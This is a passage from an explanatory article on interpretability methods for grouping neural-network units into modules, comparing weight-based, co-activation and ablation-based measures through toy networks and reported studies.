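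This rule doesn't guarantee that the clusters are right. The last row of the table applies it to the four-unit network, where the grouping by input scores better, 0.33 to 0.67. If the outgoing weights were given length √2 instead, the grouping by output would score better by the same margin. Filan and colleagues chose √2 to preserve the benefits of a common way of setting initial weights, a reason unrelated to where modules lie.

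The best candidate for a natural scale gives each neuron incoming and outgoing weights of equal length. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that ReLU networks trained from small initial weights stay close to this balance, so the convention has some basis in how such networks develop. Networks that start out unbalanced, however, need not end up balanced. On the four-unit network, this scale gives a tie, which seems correct for a symmetrical ring. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that rescaling a neuron also affects learning, by changing how fast its incoming and outgoing weights change direction relative to each other. The size of a weight may therefore give information about how a network would continue to learn, even when it gives none about what the network computes now.

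One can also replace the raw weights with a quantity that rescaling does not change. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), which ranks units for removal, multiplies the variance of a unit's activation by the squared length of its outgoing weights. For h1 this is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 before rescaling by 10 and 25 × 0.01 = 0.25 after. But calculating the variance requires running the network on a dataset, so this method loses the main advantage of using weights alone.

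### Weights that serve no purpose

Fixing the scale would not be enough for language models, because many of their connections are by-products of fitting many features into limited space. Every layer reads from and adds to the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token. Researchers think models represent many more features than this list has entries. If so, the features' directions can't all be at right angles, and each overlaps a little with many others. This arrangement is called superposition.

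A virtual weight is the direct linear effect of one component on another, found by multiplying the weight matrices between them. If one feature adds the vector d to the residual stream and a later feature reads along the vector e, the virtual weight between them is the dot product of d and e. When many features share the residual stream, this product is rarely zero. An interference weight is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

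An invented example shows where interference comes from. Suppose a network must copy three numbers through a layer with only two dimensions. It can give each number its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two, then read each output along the same direction and apply a ReLU. The virtual weight from each input to its own output is 1, and to each of the other outputs it is −0.5. On the input (1, 0, 0), the sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into (1, 0, 0), which matches the input. On (1, 1, 0), the network outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0), because interference halves both active outputs. If two of the numbers are rarely active together, this error is a small drawback compared with the benefit of fitting three numbers into two dimensions. But a weight grouping would find a connection between every pair of numbers, even though they are unrelated in the task.

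In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied larger versions of this network. They trained one, which passed 100 features through 20 dimensions, twice from different random starts. The weights that did the copying were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. For this network, that suggests ignoring weights that are small or don't recur. When they replaced copying with a more complicated set of connections between 128 features, passed through 16 dimensions, the useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so no size threshold could separate them.

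Another version had two sets of features that never occurred together. The virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. A method that uses absolute weights would therefore put some features that never occur together in the same module. Olah and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, and toy models can show only that interference is possible.

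### Interference in a trained language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a real but very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Their transformer has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its feed-forward block with a transcoder, which predicts the block's output from its input using many sparse features, and kept the prediction error as a correction. Because the transformer has no normalisation steps, they could multiply out every path. This produced 331 million virtual weights linking tokens, positions, features and logits, the scores that determine the probability of each possible next token.

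Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a is the list of the weight's contributions to all the logits, Var_p is their variance when each token counts in proportion to its predicted probability p, and E is the average over the training text. Variance is the right measure because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were. For a weight w that runs from a source with activation s to the logit of one token j, the formula becomes

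effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)]

Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when one removes the weight. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. Removing the weight lowers the logit of j by sw, so

helpfulness = E[log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw·c]

where c is 1 if j was the correct token and 0 otherwise. For a weight that raises the logit of j, the first term is negative: without the weight, other tokens get more probability. The second term is the damage done by its removal when j was correct.

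Two made-up weights show why size is misleading. Both come from a source with activation 1, and the averages include only places where the source is active.

| Weight | Probability of j | How often j is correct | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | never | 0.0045 | −0.001 |
| 1 | 50% | half the time | 0.125 | 0.12 |

The smaller weight is about 28 times as effective, because it acts on a token that is a serious candidate.

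The same thing happens in the trained model. Its training text includes titles in capitals, and it can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse. Other paths through the model suppress "utions" so strongly that the harm is slight, and the weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top entries were also plausible continuations in capitals. An imperfect feature-finding method can't explain the large weight to "utions", because this path runs directly from tokens to tokens.

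Large weights are sometimes helpful. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights, which favour the bytes that begin Chinese characters, are very helpful. Another responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, yet its largest weights favour tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones. Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights scattered across the whole range of sizes.

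Weights can also mislead when two real effects cancel out. One feature fires on newlines in computer code, and its largest positive inputs come from the token's position in the text. Position reaches the feature both directly and through attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens. These two inputs sum to a nearly constant value, so position explains almost nothing about when the feature fires. The most effective direct inputs come from blank-space tokens, whose negative weights keep the feature off where the surrounding code would otherwise switch it on.

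Across the whole model, the most effective weights are almost all helpful, and in every family of weights the most effective helpful one is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights are mixed in the middle of the range. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, compared with a total loss of 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss far more.

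Keeping 15% of the 331 million weights still leaves about 50 million to read, or 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 48% were helpful on average, but 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness. Turner and colleagues conclude that better scoring won't make this model much sparser, and that the tokens and features themselves may be the wrong units to connect. The same network can have dense connections between one set of units and sparse connections between another. Parameter decomposition, which splits the weights themselves into components, is one attempt to find better units.

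Measuring weights by their effects also solves the rescaling problem, since removing a connection changes the output by the same amount however the neurons are scaled. But in the four-unit network, the possible ways of grouping the ring's units are tied again. Removing any one of the eight connections takes x1 or x2 out of one output, which lowers that output by 1.5 on average, so all eight connections are equally strong.

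### Adding co-activation to the weights

Helpfulness is expensive to compute even for a tiny model. A cheaper filter is to check whether two features are ever active together. In Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights join pairs of features that never were in millions of tokens of text. A positive weight to a feature that is always off when the source is on does nothing, so one can discount it. Anthropic researchers did this by multiplying the virtual weight V_ij from feature i to feature j by a co-activation statistic:

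V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

where a_i and a_j are the two activations. After this correction, a feature's strongest connections made more sense to human readers. Turner and colleagues found that related measures agree closely with effectiveness.

Multiplying co-activation by weight compensates for a defect in each. The weights rule out features that fire together only because of a common cause, since the product is zero without a direct connection, and co-activation shows which connections the model uses. But the product is also zero when a strong negative weight always switches its target off, because the two features never fire together, even though the connection may be essential. The blank-space inputs to the newline feature are an example. Effectiveness avoids this problem because it recalculates whether the target would have fired without the weight.

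The score can also be high for a tiny weight between two features that often fire together, possibly because they share a cause. It still depends partly on scale. Doubling a source's activation and halving its outgoing weights leaves the score unchanged, but doubling the target's incoming weights doubles it.

### Networks with few connections

One can limit useless weights during training instead of filtering them out afterwards. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. They kept fewer and fewer entries until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Zero times any number is zero, so rescaling cannot create or remove a connection in such a model.

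Gao and colleagues then looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. They froze as many units as possible at their average activation, and the remaining units formed the circuit. At the same overall loss, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models. Freezing everything outside a circuit preserved the model's performance on the task, and ablating only the circuit severely reduced that performance.

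One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One of its neurons responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines the answer. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues think one could have found the circuit from the weights, without any examples of the task.

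Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the circuit should fail on long nested lists. It does, and so do dense models of similar ability. The explanation predicted a mistake nobody had looked for, which is strong evidence that it is right. However, the circuit's main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without data from the task.

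Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model can improve both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect the method to reach the abilities of the best models. To partly get around these limits, they trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with linear maps translating between their activations. When they changed the "type of quotation mark" signal in a sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other kind of mark.

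A small circuit can also misrepresent the sparse model it came from. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the same search found a circuit for a nonsense task: continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. This circuit reached over 95% accuracy with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".

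Drori also searched for circuits that predict "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, using only sentences where one name was male and the other female. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it almost none, evidently because they predicted the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori attributes this to the search for circuits rather than the sparse training. The search set ablated units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori thinks using averages might give more faithful circuits, but then even matching a pronoun to a name takes around 100 nodes.

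## Grouping units by their effects on the output

Researchers who measure effects have to choose a value to replace each activation, as Drori did. They also have to decide how many units to alter at once, which output to record, and whether to let the rest of the network respond. These choices can change how the units in a layer are grouped by effect.

### Ways to measure an effect

Let y be an output and h_i the activation of unit i on one input. Researchers use five main measures:

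- Single ablation removes one unit and records how much y falls.
- Joint ablation does the same to several units at once.
- The gradient, ∂y/∂h_i, is the rate at which y changes when h_i changes slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all units, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each.
- Attribution usually multiplies the two, h_i · ∂y/∂h_i. This estimates the effect of setting the unit to zero, on the assumption that y changes along a straight line. Integrated gradients is a more careful version that averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as all zeros, to the actual values. Its attributions add up to the difference in y between the two ends of the path.
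- The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint venture among the partners. One removes all the units, puts them back one at a time, and records how much y changes when unit i returns. The Shapley value is the average of this change over every possible order.

As a formula, the Shapley value of unit i is

φ_i = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over the n! orders, S is the set of units that come before i in a given order, and v(S) is the output with only those units in place. The values of all units add up to the difference between the intact output and the output with everything removed. Even 36 units have about 4 × 10⁴¹ orders, so in practice one averages over a random sample.

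In the four-unit network, y1 = h1 + h3. On the input (1, 2), ablation to zero, attribution and the Shapley value all assign 1 to h1 and 2 to h3. They agree because the network only adds its units together, and they can disagree when units interact.

### From effects to groups

Each unit is given a list of its effects, with one entry per output or one per combination of output and input. A clustering algorithm then groups the units by the similarity of their lists, often measured by cosine similarity, which ignores overall magnitude. In the four-unit network, the similarity is 1 within {h1, h3} and within {h2, h4}, and 0 between the two pairs.

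Grouping units by their effects can still reproduce the co-activation grouping if the analyst records only the total, y1 + y2, on each input. Zeroing either h1 or h2 lowers the total by x1, and zeroing either h3 or h4 lowers it by x2. Clustering these effects across inputs therefore gives {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}, which are the co-activation groups. Every unit's activation has the same influence on the total, so the effects differ only when the activations do. Recording y1 and y2 separately keeps the two groupings distinct.

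### Activity and contribution in a small recurrent network

*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) examines how well a unit's activity predicts its effect. It begins with 30 sine waves, at six frequencies and five amplitudes, as inputs to an imaginary neuron, and calculates the Shapley value of each wave at each moment. When the neuron added the waves, each wave's contribution was the wave itself. When the neuron also doubled the sum, each contribution was twice the wave. When it passed the sum through tanh, the contributions no longer looked like sine waves.

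An example with two inputs, where the output is the tanh of their sum, shows why. If both inputs equal 1, the output is tanh(2) = 0.96, and each contributes 0.48. If one equals 1 and the other −1, the output is 0, but their contributions are 0.76 and −0.76. An input of 1 can therefore contribute 0.48 or 0.76, depending on the other input.

Fakhar and colleagues then trained an echo state network, a recurrent network in which training adjusts only the weights to the output. The network had 36 internal units and learned to continue a standard chaotic signal, the Mackey–Glass series. They removed many combinations of units to calculate each unit's contribution to the output over time. One unit made a large contribution even though its activity was nearly flat, staying between −0.0003 and 0.007. The correlation between activity and contribution was positive for some units, negative for others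 and near zero for the rest. Three units had very similar activity, even though one had the highest correlation, one had the lowest and one had a correlation near zero.

The nearly silent unit contributes a lot to the output partly because a large output weight can amplify a tiny signal. The unit with the largest output weight did have small activity and large contributions, and the unit with the smallest weight showed the opposite. But output weights don't explain the correlations near zero, because correlation ignores scale and a negative weight would only turn a correlation of 1 into −1. For these, Fakhar and colleagues point to how the remaining units interact once some are missing.

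Fakhar and colleagues retrained the output weights after each removal to keep the damaged network stable. Each unit's measured contribution is therefore what the network loses after retraining, which may differ from what the unit does in the original network. In a supplementary analysis, they repeated the removals with the output weights fixed, and they report that retraining did not create the mismatch between activity and contribution.

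### Decomposing contributions instead of activations

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* applies a similar idea to ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. For each image, the method, CODEC, uses integrated gradients to attribute the score of the network's top category to the channels of a layer. Over 50,000 images, this gives a table with a row for each channel and a column for each image. A sparse autoencoder then rewrites each column as a sum of a few modes, which are fixed patterns of contribution across channels. The paper runs the same procedure on the activations for comparison.

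A ReLU channel's activation is never negative, but its contribution can be, so a very active channel may lower the top score. At every layer, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. The contribution modes matched the image categories better than the activation modes did, most clearly in the middle layers, although the autoencoder was not given the category labels.

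In the main test, an ablation, the experimenters found the mode that best tracked each category and removed that mode's strongest channels. Removing 2% of channels this way greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders but left accuracy on other categories largely intact. When the experimenters kept only those channels, the network could classify black widows and little else. Across the 1,000 categories, eliminating the network's ability to recognize a category required removing fewer channels when they were chosen using contribution modes than when they were chosen using activation modes.

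This comparison somewhat favours contribution modes, because attribution is an estimate of what ablation will do. The results from ViT-B, a vision transformer, are more surprising. In two of the three kinds of layer tested, activation modes tracked the categories better than contribution modes, yet removing contribution modes did more selective damage. In the deeper half of the residual stream, removing the activation mode that best tracked a category hurt other categories more than that one, so how well a mode tracked a category was a poor guide to what the classification depended on. Ablation was less effective overall than in ResNet-50, and the experimenters suspect that adding up contributions across image patches may not suit a transformer.

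CODEC's modes group channels by when they are active as well as by their effects. An attribution is an activation multiplied by a sensitivity, so two channels share a mode when they are active on the same images and raise the top score on those images. Two channels with identical effects would be in different modes if they were never active on the same image. The modes also overlap, and the analysis kept only positive contributions, which leaves out channels that work by suppression.

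### Redundant units

Suppose two units carry the same signal, u1 = u2 = 1, and feed the output y = min(1, u1 + u2). Removing either unit leaves y at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. By contrast, the output z = max(0, u1 + u2 − 1) is 1 when both units are present and 0 when either is removed.

| Measure for u1 | y, where either unit is enough | z, where both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0 | 1 |
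| Joint ablation with u2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Grouping units by the effects of single ablations would put the two copies of y's input together with units that do nothing. Grouping by gradients has the same problem, because y is flat around the point where both copies are on. The Shapley value avoids this problem because whichever copy is restored first raises y by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/2 on average.

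But the Shapley value is also 1/2 for z, where the unit restored last gets all the credit. An engineer who wants to switch off a behaviour needs to know which units are redundant and which are necessary, and the Shapley value cannot distinguish them.

Ablating units together can reveal redundancy that ablating them one at a time misses. If three units carry copies of the same signal, ablating only one or two of them would show no effect. A layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, so one needs some idea of which units might substitute for each other. Measuring co-activation takes little compute and can suggest candidates, because units that carry copies of a signal activate together.

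### Self-repair in language models

In the example above, both copies are active all along, but ablation in a language model can also change what the remaining components do. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports this in a 7-billion-parameter model completing 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

One study compared two quantities for each layer. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt and later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though the replacement also removes information that later layers use, which one might expect to make the total effect larger.

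Two responses to ablation explain the gap. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 in one example, layer 20 began to contribute more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less when the ablation had already reduced it. In the middle layers of the model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused this kind of compensation, since it trains a network to cope with missing parts, but this model was trained without it.

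Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. Self-repair appeared in models of several sizes and families, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

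Some self-repair requires no change in any other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division magnifies everything left in it. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for about 30% of self-repair.

How much of a head's direct contribution ablation hides also depends on the model's size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They ablated heads that retrieve the right name, removing a direct contribution of 0.5 logits from each Pythia model they compared. The 410-million-parameter model made up for all of it and ended about 0.05 logits better than before, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered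 only about 0.12 logits.

Holding the responding components at their original values controls for self-repair. Gupta and colleagues did this for the heads that took over and for "copy-suppression" heads, which normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. The table gives the results, in logits, for a separate set of prompts.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss with other heads free | Loss with responding heads held |
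|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, plain ablation suggests that the retrieval heads do slight harm, but removing them while holding the other heads fixed causes a loss of 0.73 logits. This control, however, puts the model in a state that no input would produce, because the retrieval heads are gone but the other heads behave as though they were there. In the two larger models in the table, the loss with the other heads fixed exceeds the contribution removed, so it can't simply be the retrieval heads' true share. These results also come from one narrow task, so the trend with size may not hold on other tasks.

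### The value that replaces an activation

A different replacement value can also change the grouping. Here are three invented units:

- P always equals 2 and adds its value to the output.
- R equals 0 or 4 with equal probability and adds 2 × max(0, R − 2).
- U equals 0 or 4 with equal probability and is not connected to the output.

| Unit | Average change when set to zero | When set to its mean | When resampled from another input |
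|---|---|---|---|
| P | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| R | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| U | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zero ablation groups P with R. Mean ablation groups P with the unconnected unit, because P is always at its mean. Resampling groups all three together, because R still adds 4 half the time, but on the wrong inputs. Recording the size of the change on each input, instead of the signed average, would reveal R's effect under resampling, but P would still appear to have no effect. Whether P belongs with R depends on whether supplying a constant counts as an effect. The same problem arises in a real model with Yavuz's twelve neurons for capital cities, which mattered when zeroed but not when swapped.

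Zero ablation can also disturb parts of the network that the experimenter did not mean to change. Rushing and Nanda found a head in the last layer of a small Pythia model whose removal could raise the correct token's logit even when the head's own contribution to that logit was positive. The final rescaling must have caused this, because no other component came after the head.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single detail. If a neuron has some value on one statement and another on its partner, the dose of a replacement value v is

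λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint of the two values and Δ is the partner's value minus the statement's own. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it.

Suppose a neuron equals 3 on the true statement in a pair and 1 on the false one. Zeroing it gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which reverses the signal and doubles it, and a dose of +2 on the false statement, which doubles the signal without reversing it. In both cases, the rest of the network receives a signal for "false" at twice the normal strength, so zeroing the neuron doesn't remove its signal. Setting the neuron to 2 gives a dose of 0 on both statements. But on another pair, where the neuron equals 2.2 and 2.0, setting it to 2 gives a dose of −1 on the true statement, which completely reverses the signal.

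The control is to try several doses instead of one. When Ahmad and colleagues did this in four language models, they found one or two neurons per model that carried more than half of the true-or-false verdict. They then measured how the contributions of later neurons and directions changed as they altered those core neurons. Between doses of 1 and −1, the changes roughly followed a straight line:

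E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the dose, and γ is the strength of the link to the core neurons. Of the 81 neurons and directions that the core could reach, 68 had a reliable link. γ was negative for 52 of these, so they counteracted the core.

This suggests a simpler explanation of self-repair. The later units oppose the core neurons even without an ablation, and when an ablation weakens the core, their opposition weakens too. This explanation fits the late feed-forward layers that McGrath and colleagues described, and seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task showed the same pattern. But most of their evidence comes from one true-or-false task, and they chose the units for their links to words about truth. The noisy repair that Rushing and Nanda saw in ordinary text may also have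 other causes.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

Patching usually avoids extreme values, because it copies in activations that the model really produces. This protection weakens when one patches only a direction within a layer. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, illustrate the problem with a network of three hidden units. With one sign changed to keep the arithmetic simple, it computes

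- h1 = x
- h2 = 0
- h3 = x
- y = 2h2 + h3

The output always equals x, which it receives through h3. The unit h1 varies with x but has no outgoing connections, and h2 is connected to the output but is never active.

We can now patch the direction halfway between h1 and h2, copying the activation along it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. This adds 2 to both h1 and h2, so the hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as one would expect if this direction carried x. But the patch used information from h1, which is disconnected from the output, and changed the output through h2, which is normally dormant, while h3 stayed at 1.

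Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task. They searched one feed-forward block for a direction that encodes which name comes first, optimising for the effect of patching it. For comparison, they also searched the residual stream just after the block, where earlier work suggested this information would be. The table gives the average fall in the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means the preference has disappeared.

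| Place | Direction found | Only the part later weights can read | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Swapping the block's whole activation slightly strengthened the original answer. If the block carried the position of the names, this swap should have worked at least roughly as well as swapping one direction in it. Makelov and colleagues could still find an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They recommend patching in places like the residual stream, which all the information has to pass through, so that no pathway can carry the real signal around the patch.

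In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers. They argue that such directions reflect how the network works, and that ordinary representations usually include some variation that later weights cannot read. To show that the test is too strict, they apply it to h3, which everyone agrees carries x in the toy network. When they patch only the readable part of h3's direction, the output reaches 1.8 instead of 5.

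That figure depends on whether the readable part of a direction, which is shorter than the original vector, is restored to length 1. Wu and colleagues leave it short. Restoring it brings the output to 5, rather than making the gap even larger as they expected. The output is also 5 for the dormant direction, because a network with one output has only one direction that the output can read. The readable-part test therefore cannot separate the good direction from the bad one in this toy network, which supports their doubts about the test, though for a different reason than theirs.

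They also object that the effect in GPT-2 is small. Patching the block's direction changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2% of cases, while similar searches in their own work often reach about 85%. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components contribute to the task, so patching one cannot be expected to have a large effect.

Both sides could be right about different claims. The direction does give some control over the output, as Wu and colleagues argue, but the whole-activation patch is good evidence that the block does not normally carry the signal. Grouping directions by their effects therefore requires the whole-activation patch as a control, along with a check that patched activations stay within the range of ordinary runs. The toy network fails this check because patching moves h2 from its constant 0 to 2. Without these checks, the dormant direction would be put in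 the same module as h3.

### Selective damage without a selective function

Ablation can suggest the wrong function even when there is no redundancy, repair or dormant pathway. In the microprocessor Jonas and Kording studied, grouping transistors by their effects would put those needed only for Donkey Kong into their own module, which a researcher might wrongly call the Donkey Kong module.

The problem is that the outputs can separate the transistors into at most eight groups. Each transistor gets three yes-or-no entries, one for whether each of the three games starts without it. All the transistors whose removal stopped every game therefore fall into the same group, even if they do different things. A double dissociation between two games would not help much, because each game might rely on a different basic operation.

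The control is to measure more detailed outputs and to test new programs chosen for the operations they share. If a transistor helps with a certain kind of addition, removing it should produce wrong sums and break both the game and an accounting program that needs those sums. If the transistor serves only Donkey Kong, the accounting program should still run normally.

The black widow channels in ResNet-50 need a similar test, comparing black widows with other spiders such as tarantulas and garden spiders. The main comparison was with other categories picked at random, and most of the 1,000 categories are not spiders, so channels that respond to any spider would pass as specific to black widows.

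## Experiments that compare the groupings on one network

Most studies compute one kind of grouping on one kind of network, so their results might differ because the networks differ. Testing whether the groupings themselves disagree requires computing several of them for the same layer of the same trained network, as Lange and colleagues did in small image classifiers.

### Eight measures of similarity

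Lange and colleagues scored the similarity of every pair of units with four formulas. Each score is the absolute value of an average, E, over held-out test images:

- Covariance (upstream): E[(h_i − m_i)(h_j − m_j)]
- Input sensitivity (upstream): E[Σ (∂h_i/∂x_d)(∂h_j/∂x_d)], summed over the pixels x_d
- Output sensitivity (downstream): E[Σ (∂y_o/∂h_i)(∂y_o/∂h_j)], summed over the logits y_o
- Loss Hessian (downstream): E[∂²L/∂h_i∂h_j], where L is the loss

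Here h_i is the activation of unit i and m_i is its average. Two units have similar input sensitivity if changing the same pixels changes both of them, and similar output sensitivity if slightly changing either one changes the same logits. The Hessian measures how much one unit's effect on the loss depends on the other's activation.

Each formula also has a normalised version, which divides the score S_ij by √(S_ii S_jj) so that a few highly variable units can't dominate. For covariance, this gives the absolute correlation. None of the eight measures involves ablation. The downstream ones use derivatives, which can miss the effects of redundant units.

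In the four-unit network, both upstream formulas pair h1 with h2 and h3 with h4. Output sensitivity pairs h1 with h3 and h2 with h4, and so does the Hessian if the loss is squared error.

To turn similarities into clusters, Lange and colleagues used the modularity score Q from network science. One drops each unit's similarity to itself and divides the other scores by their total, so that they add up to 1. Then

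Q = Σ (e_c − a_c²)

where the sum runs over the clusters, e_c is the share of all similarity that lies between units in cluster c, and a_c is the share attached to the units in c, whichever units are at the other end. The a_c² term is what one would expect inside the cluster if similarity were spread at random. By covariance, the co-activation grouping of the four units scores 1 − (¼ + ¼) = 0.5, and the effect grouping scores 0 − (¼ + ¼) = −0.5. By output sensitivity, the scores are the other way round. Both criteria therefore report the same best Q for this layer while disagreeing completely about which units belong together.

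An exact search for the division with the highest Q is too slow, so Lange and colleagues repeatedly split the units using eigenvectors, then moved randomly chosen units between clusters to look for a higher Q. This procedure also chooses the number of clusters.

They trained 270 networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. They used 30 training settings, with nine runs of each. The settings were nine strengths of weight decay (a penalty on squared weights), seven strengths of L1 penalty, and 14 dropout rates from 5% to 70%. They discarded 21 networks that were less than 80% accurate, which left 249, and repeated the analysis on 500 untrained networks.

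Finally, they compared the divisions using element-centric similarity, which measures how much each unit is grouped with the same units in two divisions. The score is 1 for identical divisions and, in a layer of this size, small for unrelated ones. It can be above zero even when no pair of units stays together, because each unit always shares a cluster with itself. For this reason, the two groupings of the four-unit network score 0.5.

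### Agreement within families but not between them

Lange and colleagues found that clusters from different upstream measures usually agreed well, as did clusters from different downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two groups. They had expected all eight measures to give broadly the same clusters. Normalising made little difference on average. Since every comparison used one layer of one network, only the definition of similarity could have caused the disagreement.

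Covariance and input sensitivity put the same units together, even though they use quite different calculations. If a digit classifier had no real modules, a clustering algorithm would draw arbitrary boundaries and any two measures would disagree, so arbitrary boundaries would not explain this agreement. Lange and colleagues acknowledge, however, that they don't know whether this task has a meaningful modular solution.

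The agreement within the downstream family is weaker evidence because it partly follows from how the measures are defined. In a ReLU network, the loss Hessian consists of the same derivatives ∂y_o/∂h_i that output sensitivity uses, weighted by the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits. The two measures are therefore related before any training, and much of the agreement among downstream measures did appear in the untrained networks. Agreement among the upstream measures emerged only with training. Training also slightly reduced the gap between the families, so the gap was not learned.

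Some networks differed from the average. With little regularisation of any kind, even the upstream measures hardly agreed with each other. With a strong L1 penalty, upstream clusters agreed moderately with downstream ones, but only when the downstream measures were not normalised. The main result therefore describes a typical network in this collection, and some training methods may make the two families of measures agree more closely.

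Lange and colleagues had predicted that dropout would lower Q by spreading each function over many units, but it raised Q more than either weight penalty did, especially for upstream measures. The number of clusters barely changed. Q rose because units within a cluster became more alike relative to units in other clusters.

For example, if two pairs of units have a similarity of 1 within each pair and s between units in different pairs, the score is Q = 1/(1 + 2s) − ½. If s falls from 0.25 to 0, Q rises from 0.17 to 0.5, although the clusters stay the same.

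A network trained with dropout benefits from near-copies of its units, because a copy can replace a unit that is dropped. Lange and colleagues think these copies explain the higher Q, and perhaps also why Filan and colleagues found lower n-cuts in networks trained with dropout. A set of copies is a cluster by any upstream measure, but it doesn't necessarily perform a separate sub-task.

### Clusters that matter equally

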